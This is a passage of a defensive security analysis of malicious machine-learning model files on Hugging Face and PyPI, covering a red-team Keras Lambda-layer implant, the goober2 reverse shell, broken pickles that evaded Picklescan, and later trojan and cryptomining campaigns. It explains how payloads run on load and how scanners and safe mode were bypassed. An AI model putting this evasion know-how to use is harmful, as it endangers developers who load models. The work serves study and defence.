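MITRE breaks the case into 16 steps. In its account, employees uploaded private models, Wood added malware to a model and uploaded it again, and the payload would run whenever somebody loaded it. Some steps are hypothetical. For example, MITRE says Wood "could have searched" for other models in the victim's systems. Dark Reading writes only that he could have tampered with the employees' models. Wood told ITSPmagazine that an attacker in his position can either alter a model that employees upload or add a new one they might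 want to run, but he didn't say which had worked at which company.

Someone at a target seems to have loaded one of Wood's models. In the interview, he described having C2 access inside a machine-learning pipeline, the systems a company uses to train, test and store its models. He could write to the company's internal model store, and he used his access to edit a fact in a language model such as Meta's Llama so that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

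A security alert at one company supports Wood's account. An early version of the payload triggered the alert, and he quotes the investigator's conclusion that the activity "may be expected due to machine learning training". The investigator suggested confirming this with the user who was training a model on the machine. The payload had therefore run on a computer that the company monitored, probably an engineer's. This is good testimony, but it isn't independent proof, because the quotation comes from Wood and he has named neither the engineer nor the company.

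The company did not pursue the alert further. The investigator had noticed the right activity but found an innocent explanation for it, which is easy to do where people constantly download large files and start long jobs. Wood says VirusTotal would have identified the program as Sliver if the investigator had checked it.

### From the model to a Sliver session

The model contained a short Python script that acted as a stager for Sliver. MITRE describes this as Wood embedding Sliver in the model. The script reported the machine's operating system to Wood's server, downloaded the matching Sliver implant for Linux or macOS, saved it to disk and started it in the background. The implant was named training.bin, which looks unremarkable on a machine that trains models.

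The security company Bishop Fox develops Sliver and distributes it for free. Sliver implants can reach the operator's server through encrypted connections, web traffic or DNS, the system that looks up internet names. Wood used the implant to search for passwords and keys in the machine's settings and in notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code.

The stager started the implant as a separate process, so the implant could keep running after the program that loaded the model stopped. But the implant left a file on disk, which made it easier to find than the 2022 stagers that ran only in memory. It was also noisy because the script ran again as training went on, and Wood expected at least five connections from each machine.

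### How a Lambda layer carries code

Most layers in a Keras model perform standard operations that come with the library, but a Lambda layer performs an operation that the developer writes in Python. According to the Keras documentation, as quoted by HiddenLayer, the layer exists so that developers can use "arbitrary expressions" in a model. Most of these expressions are small, such as one that divides the brightness of every pixel by 255 so that the values fall between 0 and 1.

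Keras can save a standard layer as a name and settings, because every copy of Keras has the layer's code. The developer's own function in such a layer may exist nowhere else, so Keras saves the function too. It uses Python's marshal module to write the function's bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python runs, to the file.

In one respect, a Lambda layer gives an attacker more freedom than pickle does, because it can include a new function instead of naming one that the victim already has.

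The function in a Lambda layer runs when Keras rebuilds the model, not when Keras restores the function from the file. During the rebuild, Keras passes a placeholder through the layers to work out how they fit together, which calls the function. Janus and colleagues showed that loading an altered Keras file was enough to print a message. The function can run again when the user trains the model or uses it to make a prediction.

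The model kept working because Wood's function ran the payload and then returned its input unchanged, so the rest of the model received the same numbers as before. The example in his slides has five inputs and hardly anything besides the Lambda layer, so its correct output isn't very impressive, but the principle also holds for large models.

Wood saved his models in TensorFlow's SavedModel format, which normally can't run arbitrary code. But Keras adds its own metadata to the saved model, including the function's bytecode. Loading the model with Keras is dangerous because Keras restores the function from that metadata.

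Hugging Face's pickle scanner checked which functions a pickle imports, so it was not suited to checking bytecode in Keras metadata. But Python can list the bytecode's instructions without running them, and a function that downloads and starts a program is easy to tell from one that divides by 255. Mary Walker, who worked on the research with Wood at Dropbox, wrote a free tool called bhakti that searches models for layers that can run code. According to OffSec ML, a wiki on attacks that use or target machine learning, bhakti can also watch Hugging Face for new models.

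### Keras safe mode and its flaws

Since version 2.13, Keras has had a safe mode, which is on by default in `load_model`, the usual loading function. Unless the user turns it off, safe mode blocks the loading of any Lambda layer that contains Python code.

In April 2024, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models*. CERT/CC warned that in Keras versions before 2.13, an attacker could add a Lambda layer with harmful code to a popular model and redistribute it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-3660.

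The fix was incomplete. According to Miggo, a security company that maintains a database of flaws, the new check applied to files in the Keras v3 format (.keras). It would probably not have stopped Wood's models, which used the older SavedModel format.

Safe mode has also failed on the files it was meant to cover. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* describes a bypass that lets a malicious model run code. CVE-2025-1550 is a flaw of this kind and doesn't require a Lambda layer. A .keras file names the Python classes and functions needed to rebuild the model, and Keras did not restrict those names tightly enough, which is close to the basic problem with pickle.

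Another flaw, CVE-2026-12481, brought the Lambda problem back because some functions that rebuild layers or copy models skipped the check unless the program had explicitly turned safe mode on. Rapid7 lists Keras 3.14.0 as affected. Red Hat, which includes Keras in its AI products, advises developers to put such calls inside `SafeModeScope(True)` and to load models only from sources they trust.

Defenders should keep safe mode on and Keras up to date, but given this record, they shouldn't rely on safe mode when loading a file from an unknown source.

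### What a tester's success is worth as evidence

Unlike the pickles from 2022, Wood's models have a known route to their victims, and there is good testimony that an implant called back from inside a company. The case shows that real employees will hand their models to a stranger who has registered their employer's name, but not that criminals have done the same. Wood hasn't published how many names he registered or how many companies he got into, so his success rate is unknown.

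The work required little knowledge of AI. Wood told ITSPmagazine that anyone who can operate a C2 system could do it, and that this includes most hackers. He considers delivery the harder part. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models* he calls making a malicious model "just the first step", and he worries more about site features that help an attacker get a malicious file loaded than about files that nobody will ever load. His own best delivery method worked partly by luck, since he hadn't expected employees to come to him.

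Tests like his also make it harder to tell whether the malicious models that others find are real attacks. In March 2024, Wood thought that many of those on Hugging Face came from bounty hunters and red teams, and he had recognised some of his own payloads in other people's articles. The same month, Janus and colleagues reported that malicious Lambda layers were already in circulation, and some of those may have been tests too. MITRE classifies a pair of reverse-shell models found on Hugging Face in 2025 as an "incident" but lists the attacker as "Unknown", so they may also have been a tester's work.

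## JFrog's 2024 survey of Hugging Face and the goober2 reverse shell

In late February 2024, JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and checking software, reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. It described at length a PyTorch model called baller423/goober2, which opened a reverse shell to a server in South Korea. JFrog acknowledged that most of the payloads came from researchers and bug bounty hunters. As with Wood's test models, it is hard to tell how many of these files were meant as attacks.

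### How JFrog scanned the hub

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a system that examines every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. It focuses on PyTorch and Keras files, which JFrog considered the riskiest because they are popular and ways of making them run code were already public.

A year later, JFrog (2025) explained how its scanner works. The scanner first checks whether a file contains any code, which is where many other tools stop. It then extracts the code, turns compiled parts back into readable code, and examines how each suspicious function is used. Finally, it discards the harmless cases. This step matters because, when JFrog reviewed the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked "unsafe", it judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms.

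JFrog may have worked somewhat differently in early 2024, but it already excluded false alarms from its count. It wrote that "malicious models" meant only those with "real, harmful payloads". Later in the same article, however, it says that most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts to get code running for "seemingly legitimate purposes", which is hard to reconcile with that definition. In practice, the company seems to have counted models containing code that didn't belong there, even if the code did no damage.

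### What the hundred models contained

About 95% of the models were PyTorch files and the rest were Keras, according to *AI Supply Chain Security*, an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS, and *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. JFrog itself wrote that Keras followed "closely" behind PyTorch, which doesn't fit those figures.

PyTorch's popularity explains part of the gap. Another reason is that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, takes only the weights from a TensorFlow model and ignores its layers, so a malicious Lambda layer never runs, though it still can if someone loads the file with Keras itself. An attacker who expects victims to use Hugging Face's standard code therefore does better with a pickle. The scanner may also miss more malicious TensorFlow models, since a Lambda layer's compiled code is harder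 to read than a pickle's list of function names.

*Some Models Pose Security Risk* also reports that the payload performed "object hijacking" in about half of the models and opened a reverse shell in about a fifth.

JFrog's text does not define object hijacking. In Python, an object is any item a program holds in memory, including a function. The term probably means that the pickle replaces or alters an object in the program that loads the model, so that the program later runs the attacker's version. The DeepLearning.AI article describes it as hijacking objects on users' devices, which sounds more like taking over files or hardware. Sleepy Pickle works in much the same way as the replacement described here. A replaced function could copy a company's private data to a stranger or merely prove that the replacement was possible, so the label alone doesn't show how dangerous half of the models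 were.

Some other payloads were clearly demonstrations. JFrog mentions some that contacted a server to report that the code had run, and others that opened a web page. A model called paclove/pytorchTest opened the calculator on a Mac, a traditional way for security researchers to show that they can run a program on someone else's computer without harming it.

### What happened when someone loaded goober2

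A new user, baller423, uploaded goober2, and JFrog extracted its payload with Fickling. The pickle contained a complete Python script that ran as soon as `torch.load` deserialized the file. NSFOCUS also found a complete script inside the `data.pkl` of a closely related model, which a user could trigger by running the loading code that Hugging Face provides.

The script first checked the operating system. On systems other than Windows, including Linux and macOS, it started a background thread, which let the rest of the file keep loading. The thread connected to a fixed internet address, attached the Python program's input and output to that connection, and opened a command shell.

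The Linux version redirected all output from the Python process to the attacker's server instead of the terminal. A user might have noticed this, because the terminal would have stopped showing output just after the model started to load.

On Windows, the script kept trying to connect until it succeeded. It then started PowerShell, a Windows command shell, and relayed text between PowerShell and the server. All of this ran in the foreground, so loading froze until the server answered and stayed frozen for as long as PowerShell ran. A Windows user would have seen a model that never finished loading, although JFrog calls this a silent backdoor.

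The script itself installed nothing, so on both systems the operator's access would normally have ended when the Python process that loaded the model exited. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024) and NSFOCUS both nevertheless describe the access as persistent.

The connection was also unencrypted, so a company that recorded its network traffic could have read every command. The script did not check who was at the other end, so anyone who later took over the server's address would have received the shells too, regardless of goober2's purpose.

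### The star23 models

By the time JFrog published its article, goober2 was no longer on the hub. Shortly after it disappeared, JFrog found more models with the same payload and different addresses. One of them, star23/baller13, was still online, and its script differed from goober2's only in the address and port. JFrog noted that the model's name resembled the username baller423, which suggested a connection.

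NSFOCUS found nine repositories still available under the star23 account. Hugging Face's pickle scan could flag them, but at the time the site only marked such files as unsafe and still let people download them. It did block one star23 model after several users reported it. JFrog takes these reports as a sign that the users were victims, but they may equally have seen the warning or read the pickle without loading the model.

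From the nine models, NSFOCUS extracted four addresses and looked them up in its own threat records.

| Location | Network | Earlier malicious activity on record |
|---|---|---|
| Daejeon, South Korea | KISTI, a national research institute | None |
| Colombo, Sri Lanka | Lanka Education and Research Network | None |
| Falkenstein, Germany | Hetzner, a commercial hosting company | Unspecified, October 2022 |
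| Falkenstein, Germany | Hetzner | Botnet, November 2017 to December 2019 |

The South Korean address is the one that goober2 contacted, which is much stronger evidence of a link between the two accounts than their similar names. Either one person ran both accounts, or somebody copied goober2 without changing the address it connected to, which would have given the original author access to any victims' machines.

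The German records are weaker evidence, since they were more than a year old when JFrog wrote and the addresses may have changed hands.

### The honeypot

JFrog then built a honeypot, a decoy machine that records what intruders do, and monitored it for commands from the attacker. The honeypot ran on an external server isolated from any sensitive network, and it contained fake secrets and the kinds of applications a data scientist would use.

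The honeypot connected to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command. After a day, the connection abruptly ended.

The result shows that something was listening at the address, so it was not just a placeholder. It also makes automated theft less likely, because a server programmed to collect passwords from each new victim would probably have started straight away. The lack of commands is otherwise hard to interpret. A researcher who only wanted to know whether people loaded the model would have had no reason to send any, and a criminal might have been away or might have recognised the honeypot.

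### Who was behind it

The South Korean address belongs to KREONET, a high-speed network for the country's universities and research institutes. JFrog considered this possible evidence that researchers were involved. NSFOCUS's discovery of a second academic network, in Sri Lanka, also supports this explanation. The page for star23/baller13 supports it too, because it told visitors not to download the model, a warning criminals don't usually give.

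This evidence is inconclusive. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* calls KREONET the apparent origin of goober2 and many other flagged models, but JFrog links only goober2 to the network. The address is weak evidence of who made the file, as it was for the stagers from 2022. Universities run many computers, some poorly secured, and an attacker who had broken into one could have used it to receive connections. The warning on the page would not have protected an automated system that fetched the model by name.

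JFrog argued that even a researcher should not have published these files, because security researchers should refrain from releasing working exploits or malicious code. It said goober2 broke this principle by connecting to a real outside address. A proof of concept only has to show that loading the model runs code, which it can do by opening a calculator or sending a message to the author's server. A working shell adds nothing to the demonstration, and it gives the person at the other end control of a stranger's computer.

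As Wood's tests show, a red team may have a legitimate reason to build a working shell, such as finding out how far an intruder could get. But Wood's server sent the implant only to his targets' addresses, whereas goober2 carried its payload in the file and offered a shell on the machine of anyone who loaded it. Permission from one company would not have covered the other users of a public hub.

The evidence leans towards the author being a researcher or a student, mainly because of the warning on the page and the two academic networks. Whatever the author's purpose, goober2 was clearly dangerous to users. A defender who found it on a company machine would have had to treat it as a break-in, since the shell worked and no one could have known who was on the other end or what they had done with it.

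The same approach may have continued into 2025, because one of two reverse-shell models found on the hub that year had the similar name ballr7.

### Ten of the hundred

JFrog told the news site Ars Technica that only about 10 of the 100 models were "truly malicious", meaning that they compromised the user's security when loaded. The others appeared to be harmless demonstrations, which agrees with what JFrog had written about researchers and bug bounty hunters.

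The smaller figure is also hard to reconcile with the breakdown by payload. If a fifth of the models opened reverse shells, about 20 did, twice as many as JFrog considered truly malicious, so it must have excluded some of the reverse shells as well. Those may have connected to private addresses, like the two PyTorch files uploaded from Taiwan in 2022, in which case they could not have reached anyone outside the author's network.

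The ten models may not have come from ten attackers either. Goober2 and the nine star23 repositories that NSFOCUS found also add up to ten. This could be a coincidence, and JFrog's article does not list the models it counted. But if the two groups largely overlap, most of the serious cases in the survey came from one person or a few people working together, who may have been researchers.

Either figure is tiny compared with the number of uploads to the hub. JFrog's *Software Supply Chain State of the Union 2025* (2025) counts about 444,000 new models and datasets on Hugging Face from 2021 to 2023. A hundred malicious models would be about one in 4,400 of these, and ten would be about one in 44,000. These rates are rough minimums because the scanner will have missed some malicious models.

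JFrog had put the number at "around 100", but Vumetric and NSFOCUS both wrote "at least 100". JFrog also became less cautious. Its 2025 report lists the goober2 family among three "noteworthy malicious attacks", alongside the backdoor that somebody spent years working into XZ Utils, a standard Linux component. JFrog doesn't mention South Korean researchers in the entry.

### JFrog's later counts

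JFrog is often credited with a larger figure of 400 malicious models out of more than a million. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro, attributes it to "a study by JFrog" without naming the study. The article's summary of JFrog's 2024 findings seems unreliable. It places the payloads in "model cards and metadata", but JFrog found goober2's payload in the pickle. It also lists compromised developer environments as the impact, although the only machine that JFrog describes connecting to the attacker is its own honeypot.

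JFrog's annual reports confirm that its count of malicious models rose but do not clearly establish the figure of 400. The 2025 report describes a roughly 6.5-fold increase in malicious models during 2024, a year in which Hugging Face gained over a million new models and datasets. In the press release for that report, JFrog (2025) calls the increase fivefold. Neither gives a starting number, so readers can't calculate a total from these multiples.

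JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, with payloads that included reverse shells, password theft and system commands. The hub gained about 1.4 million models and datasets in 2025. Even if all 495 had arrived that year, they would have made up about one in 2,800 of those additions. The figure of 400 in a million is a similar rate, so it is plausible as an earlier count, but its source remains uncertain.

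The later totals probably still mix demonstrations with attacks, because JFrog's scanner appears to classify its own researchers' tests as malicious. In its 2025 article, JFrog complains that other scanners labelled MustEr/vgg16_light, a Keras model that opens the Windows calculator, merely "suspicious" despite its "clear malicious intent". JFrog had said in 2024 that its research team published another test model from the same account, MustEr. JFrog's product documentation page *Detecting Malicious AI Models* uses a third MustEr model as its example of a malicious package.

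Scanners are right to flag a file that opens the calculator, because the same method could start an implant and the command has no legitimate use in an image classifier. But the number of flagged files is a poor basis for counting attackers, because it grows whenever a researcher uploads another demonstration. "System command execution", one of the payload types in the 2026 report, would cover both opening a calculator and running a password stealer.

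JFrog warns against judging danger by volume. Its 2026 report compares campaigns on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. In one, eight malicious packages leaked 83,000 secrets, while in another, about 80,000 packages carried no direct payload for users. The comparison gives no figures for downloads, leaked secrets or victims for the 495 models.

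## Two reverse-shell models that passed Hugging Face's scan in 2025

Counts such as JFrog's leave out malicious files that the scanner fails to recognise. In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for malware, reported two such files to Hugging Face. Both opened a reverse shell, and the site's own scan had not marked either unsafe. ReversingLabs named the technique "nullifAI" because it evaded the protections that people who share models rely on.

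### Two models without a warning

One repository was glockr1/ballr7. The other, under the account who-r-u0000, was named with a long row of zeros. Each held a PyTorch file with a malicious Python script at the start of its pickle. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, the script checked the operating system and opened a reverse shell to a hardcoded IP address, much as goober2's did.

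ReversingLabs lists the same address for both repositories, so one person probably made both, unless somebody copied the payload unchanged. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* mislabels the payloads as "web shells". A web shell is a script that an intruder leaves on a web server, and these files did not involve web servers.

Help Net Security thinks, based on screenshots of the deleted pages, that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. If so, their author uploaded them by about May 2024, either within a few months of JFrog's article on goober2 or before it. That timing makes the similarity between the names ballr7 and baller423 slightly more interesting, though anyone who had read the article could have imitated the name.

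Hugging Face runs two kinds of scan on uploaded files. One uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that doesn't cover pickle exploits, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. The other, the pickle scan, used Picklescan, a free static scanner that relies mainly on a denylist of dangerous functions.

The models "passed" these scans only in a loose sense. ReversingLabs writes that the scans did not flag them as unsafe, which is different from being "cleared", as a caption in the Help Net Security article describes one of them. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have ended in an error. A user who sees no warning therefore can't assume that a scanner has examined the file and found it harmless.

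### How a loader and a scanner treat a broken file

The pickle machine runs opcodes in order, as in the `print` example, without checking the whole file first. If it reaches an invalid opcode, it stops with an error, but the earlier opcodes have already run. A payload near the start of a broken pickle therefore runs even though the load fails.

Picklescan worked in the opposite order, first checking that the file was a valid pickle and only then looking for dangerous functions. ReversingLabs tested this with harmless pickles that wrote a line of text to disk. Picklescan warned about an intact pickle, but for a damaged copy it reported an error and no dangerous function. Loading the damaged copy still wrote the text to disk.

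Someone who loaded such a file would get an error message instead of a model. They might blame a bad download and try again, which would run the payload a second time. Many data scientists work in notebooks, where the Python process usually keeps running after an error, so a reverse shell could stay open. When an untrusted model fails to load, defenders should investigate the machine as thoroughly as if the load had succeeded.

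Both files also used a different type of archive from the ZIP that PyTorch expects. ReversingLabs considers this the likely reason Picklescan missed them, so the damage may not be the explanation. The archive also kept `torch.load` from opening the files normally, so a victim would have had to unpack them and load the pickle inside some other way.

ReversingLabs showed that a broken pickle could get past Picklescan, but it tested this on files it had made itself. In its press release, ReversingLabs (2025) goes further and says that attackers used corrupt pickles to evade detection. They may have, but they could also have broken the files by accident. In May, ReversingLabs conceded that the models "weren't fully functional".

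### From the report to the fix

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed Picklescan to identify threats in broken pickles. ReversingLabs announced the finding on 6 February.

According to the release notes collected in Safety CLI's *Picklescan*, version 0.0.20 added support for the type of archive these models used. Version 0.0.23 dealt with two more kinds of archive, which crashed Picklescan but which PyTorch could still open. Each release fixed a specific gap, but the general problem remained because the scanner and the loader are separate programs, and an attacker can look for any file that the two interpret differently.

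In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) looked for such disagreements among Python's own pickle tools. Pickle has no official specification. Python includes two pickle loaders, one written in Python and a faster one in C, and `pickletools`, which only lists the opcodes. Every public pickle scanner they knew of relied on `pickletools`. If `pickletools` fails on a file that a loader accepts, the scanner may not flag a file that still works. They cite the models that ReversingLabs found as a real case.

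Their tool generates random pickles, runs each one through all three programs and compares the results. It found 14 differences, all within ten minutes of starting a run. Four of them could let a malicious pickle past a scanner. The researchers confirmed this for one of the four with a pickle that ran shell commands when loaded but triggered no malware alert from Picklescan. They reported everything to Python's developers, who had fixed six of the 14 by publication, including three of the four that mattered for security. A researcher who spent about 60 hours looking for differences by hand also found 14, four of which the tool had missed, so there are probably more.

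A scanner and a machine-learning library can also differ before either reads an opcode, because each first has to find the pickle inside a larger file. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on malicious files that exploit differences in how libraries and scanners find the pickle. None of the scanners managed to scan any of the files. The researchers' own scanner follows the library's steps for finding the pickle, then imitates the pickle machine without calling any sensitive function. This is a sensible solution, but the imitation has to keep up with every change to the libraries.

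### Files without a scan result

Qin and colleagues also examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle models in them. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of these models, about one in 14. The most popular of the 685, from IBM's Granite account, had 2.6 million downloads a month.

Nothing suggests that these files are malicious. But a company that blocks only files marked "unsafe" would let all of them through, along with any attack that makes the scanner fail. A safer rule is to hold back every file that lacks a completed scan. A second scanner can reduce the number of files held back. In a test reported in *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), two other scanners caught all 48 malicious sets of files that one scanner had not finished scanning.

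### A probable experiment with a usable method

The two uploads looked to ReversingLabs like a proof of concept for a new method rather than an attack in progress, because neither imitated a popular model or used a name that a hurried user might mistake for a trusted one. Few people looking for a useful model would choose one named with a row of zeros. The unusual archive also suggests a test, since an attacker who wanted victims would have had good reason to make the file load normally. ReversingLabs does not name any victims.

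ReversingLabs still considered the method a danger to developers. Users of model hubs routinely load files from strangers, and someone else could put the same payload in a more convincing repository. In the press release, co-founder Tomislav Pericin said the missed detection mattered more than the files themselves because it pointed to wider problems that would grow.

ReversingLabs has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that flagged the two models. The product detected pickles that could execute code, start other programs or use the network, abilities that ReversingLabs admits are not always signs of malice. But its argument about Picklescan doesn't depend on the product, because the test with harmless files showed the weakness directly. Hugging Face changed the scanner in response.

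The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source cloud software, lists the case in its catalogue of software supply-chain attacks. CNCF's *nullifAI* puts it under "Trust and Signing" because the attack relied on people's trust in models hosted on Hugging Face. Digital signatures would have been little help here because, as Hugging Face points out, a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. Neither account seems to have impersonated anyone, so a signature would only have confirmed that who-r-u0000 had uploaded a model.

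### Fake Alibaba packages on PyPI

A few months later, on 19 May 2025, somebody uploaded three packages with a malicious PyTorch file to PyPI, the public index from which Python users install software. The packages were named aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk, ai-labs-snippets-sdk and aliyun-ai-labs-sdk. Aliyun is Alibaba's cloud service, and an SDK, or software development kit, is a set of tools for building programs that use a service. The uploader presented the packages as an SDK for Alibaba's AI Labs, but ReversingLabs found that they had no connection with AI Labs and none of the promised functions.

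Two of the three packages contained a malicious PyTorch model. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) identifies them as the two with "snippets" in their names and says their uploader also chose a username resembling Aliyun's.

In both packages, a short start-up script loaded the model, and the pickle in the model then ran the payload. ReversingLabs writes that this happened immediately upon installation, but according to OSV's public record of one of the packages, *MAL-2025-5094* (2025), it happened when a program imported the package. OSV's account fits how Python works, because Python runs a package's start-up script on import. An investigator therefore needs to know which machines imported the package as well as which ones installed it.

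ReversingLabs calls the payload an infostealer, a term that usually suggests stolen passwords. This one took less:

- information about the logged-in user
- the machine's network address
- the name of the organisation the machine belonged to
- the contents of `.gitconfig`, the settings file of Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to their code

A `.gitconfig` file normally holds the programmer's name, email address and preferences. It can contain passwords or access keys only if somebody has added them. OSV classes the package as malicious but describes the risk from the collected data as "limited". The data would be most useful for planning a later attack, because the attacker would learn who works where and how to contact them.

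The payload looked up the organisation's name in the settings of AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program popular in China. ReversingLabs takes this and the theft of `.gitconfig` as a strong sign that the likely targets were developers in China. JFrog adds that the payload sent the data to Alibaba cloud storage. Such traffic would attract little attention at a company that already uses Alibaba's services.

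A bug bounty hunter could also use the same data to prove which company's machine had run the code. Neither ReversingLabs nor JFrog suggests this, and such proof wouldn't require copying all of `.gitconfig`. But nobody has named the person behind the packages or shown that they used the data.

The three packages were on PyPI for less than 24 hours, and ReversingLabs estimates that they were downloaded about 1,600 times in total. Most of the downloads were of ai-labs-snippets-sdk, which stayed up longest. Far fewer people were probably affected, because mirror sites and security companies automatically download new packages. These automated systems could account for many of the downloads, which averaged only about 100 for each of the 16 releases ReversingLabs lists.

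It is also unclear how a victim would have come across the packages. ReversingLabs thinks the attacker probably used phishing or some other deception, such as a message telling developers to install the kit.

### Why checks for code can miss a model

The attacker on PyPI used the pickle to hide malicious code, whereas in the Hugging Face repositories the pickle was used to get a program to run. Installing and importing a Python package already runs its author's code, so the start-up script could have collected the data itself.

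A tool that checks packages for malware typically reads the Python source files and looks for suspicious behaviour, such as collecting private files and sending them to an unknown server. In the two packages that contained a model, the script only had to load a file called model.pt, as many legitimate machine-learning packages do. The malicious code was in the model, which the tool may treat as data and skip.

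To find the payload, a tool would have to recognise model.pt as an archive, unpack it, read the pickle's opcodes and examine the Python code stored there as text. In some versions the attacker had encoded that text, so the tool would also have to decode it. ReversingLabs wrote in May 2025 that security tools were only beginning to support this kind of analysis. Hugging Face's pickle scan didn't check the model because it never passed through the hub.

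Safe loading settings are also less useful when the model comes in a package. A user who downloads a model from a hub usually writes the code that loads it, or at least chooses the program that does. Here the attacker supplied both the model and the loading code, so the attacker could turn off PyTorch's limits on which functions a pickle may call.

OSV's record of ai-labs-snippets-sdk is dated 19 May, the day the packages appeared, so somebody seems to have noticed the package within hours. ReversingLabs credits its own discovery to its product's new ability to unpack model files and flag any that could execute code or start another program.

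## Fake models that installed trojans, reverse shells and miners

The two broken models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face were probably an experiment. Three other reports, from mid-2025 to October 2026, describe uploads that would have been more useful to a real attacker. Rapid7 found files that installed a trojan, and an analyst found a supposed language model that opened a reverse shell. Pluto Security found a campaign that mined cryptocurrency on other people's servers, the only case with evidence of infected machines.

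### How Rapid7's trojan reached a machine

While hunting for malicious pickles, Rapid7 found a suspicious Hugging Face account with four .pth files. Christiaan Beek wrote about the find on the Rapid7 blog around the start of July 2025 and explained the contents of three of the files, which are tiny pickles that fetch an implant for the attack framework VShell.

Two of the files are named kcp and ws, probably after the network protocols KCP and WebSocket. The operator seems to have prepared the same implant for different kinds of connection. KCP is fast, but company firewalls often block the type of traffic it uses, while WebSocket traffic looks much like ordinary web browsing. To allow for differences between machines, the commands in each file try one common Linux download tool and, if that fails, another.

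The implant that Rapid7 ran reached its C2 server through Cloudflare Tunnel. A small program on the attacker's server opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, which assigns the server a temporary web address and relays traffic to it. The victim's network records show only a connection to Cloudflare, which also carries traffic for many ordinary websites.

The tunnel hid less than the operator may have wanted. Only the third file's implant, which came from Hugging Face, used it. The kcp and ws files contain the IP address of the server that supplies their implant, so anyone who reads the opcodes can find it. The free temporary tunnel addresses also all end in the same Cloudflare domain, so a company that doesn't use these tunnels can search its logs for that domain.

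The operator also did little to hide the use of VShell. The implant's settings contained the word "vshell", and the address behind the tunnel displayed VShell's control page.

The files look like the work of someone who wanted to control other people's machines, because a demonstration would not need an implant, a public server or a relay to conceal the server. Rapid7 adds that attackers have used VShell in real campaigns, including a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group known as UNC5174. The use of VShell is weak evidence of who uploaded these files, because modified copies still circulate after its developer removed the source code from GitHub, and a red team could also have used one.

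It is less clear how the operator expected to find victims. Nobody looking for an image classifier would choose a 495-byte file called ws.pth, and Rapid7 describes no attempt to make the files resemble a particular model. The operator may have meant to send somebody a link, or to have another program load the file. Hugging Face would then have served mainly as free storage on a trusted site.

### A Qwen2 model without weights

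On 30 March 2026 an analyst found a repository called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, whose configuration file described a model from Alibaba's Qwen2 family of language models. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository held a 10.2 KB archive instead of weights. The archive contained a pickle that opened a reverse shell to a server rented from Amazon in Singapore.

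Together, the configuration file and the standard file name pytorch_model.bin let Hugging Face's Transformers library load the repository with the usual single command. By contrast, users had to unpack the models that ReversingLabs found by hand before loading them.

The pickle used a function that waits for the command it starts to finish. Loading the model would therefore have hung while the attacker stayed connected, then failed because there were no weights to return. If nobody was listening at the other end, the user would have seen only an error.

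The command needed a Linux or macOS shell, so not everyone who loaded the file would have been at risk. PyTorch's default limits on pickle should also have stopped this call on an up-to-date machine, though the write-up doesn't mention this.

When the analyst looked, every scanner result on the repository's page was either "No issue" or "Queued". The write-up concludes that all the scanners missed the payload, but a queued scanner hasn't yet examined the file. The write-up attributes the "No issue" results to the archive, which was in the tar format that old versions of PyTorch used. According to the write-up, `torch.load` still opens such files, while scanners that expect a ZIP fail on them or skip them. This is plausible, because an unexpected archive probably also explains why Picklescan missed the models from 2025. But the write-up doesn't describe running a scanner on the file to check.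 It also calls this the first confirmed use of the tar method outside research, which is hard for one analyst to establish.

The uploader changed the repository 12 times, seven times within about an hour and a half on 27 March and five times within 11 minutes the next day. The analyst interprets this as an attacker refining the payload. A student or researcher struggling to get an exploit to work would have left the same history, and the account name contains the word "Testing". The disguise was also weak, since neither the account nor the repository had "Qwen" in its name. However, the shell connected to a public address, so it could have given somebody control of a stranger's computer. The write-up doesn't say whether the server ever responded.

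All of this comes from one analyst's page. Hugging Face removed the repository after the report, and the page doesn't include a hash, a fingerprint others could use to identify copies of the file. The account is detailed and fits what others have found, but it remains unconfirmed.

### Mining on other people's graphics cards

Pluto Security found a much larger campaign, with 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, as Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news story *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The campaign began in September 2026. Its repositories posed as small Qwen2 models for testing. The attacker targeted people who use Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics cards, because those cards can also mine cryptocurrency.

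The attacker relied on `trust_remote_code`, the option that lets Transformers run a repository's own Python files when the library has no built-in code for the model's design. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) calls the execution of untrusted code during loading a critical security concern for such hubs. In Pluto's case, the malicious program started before any model had loaded, and the attacker did not need to exploit a software flaw. PyTorch's restrictions on pickle would not have helped, because the code was outside the weights file and did not run through pickle.

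Transformers has built-in support for Qwen2, so a genuine Qwen2 model doesn't need `trust_remote_code`, and instructions to turn it on should have raised suspicion. But if a program that serves models turns the option on by itself when it loads one, the user may never see the choice.

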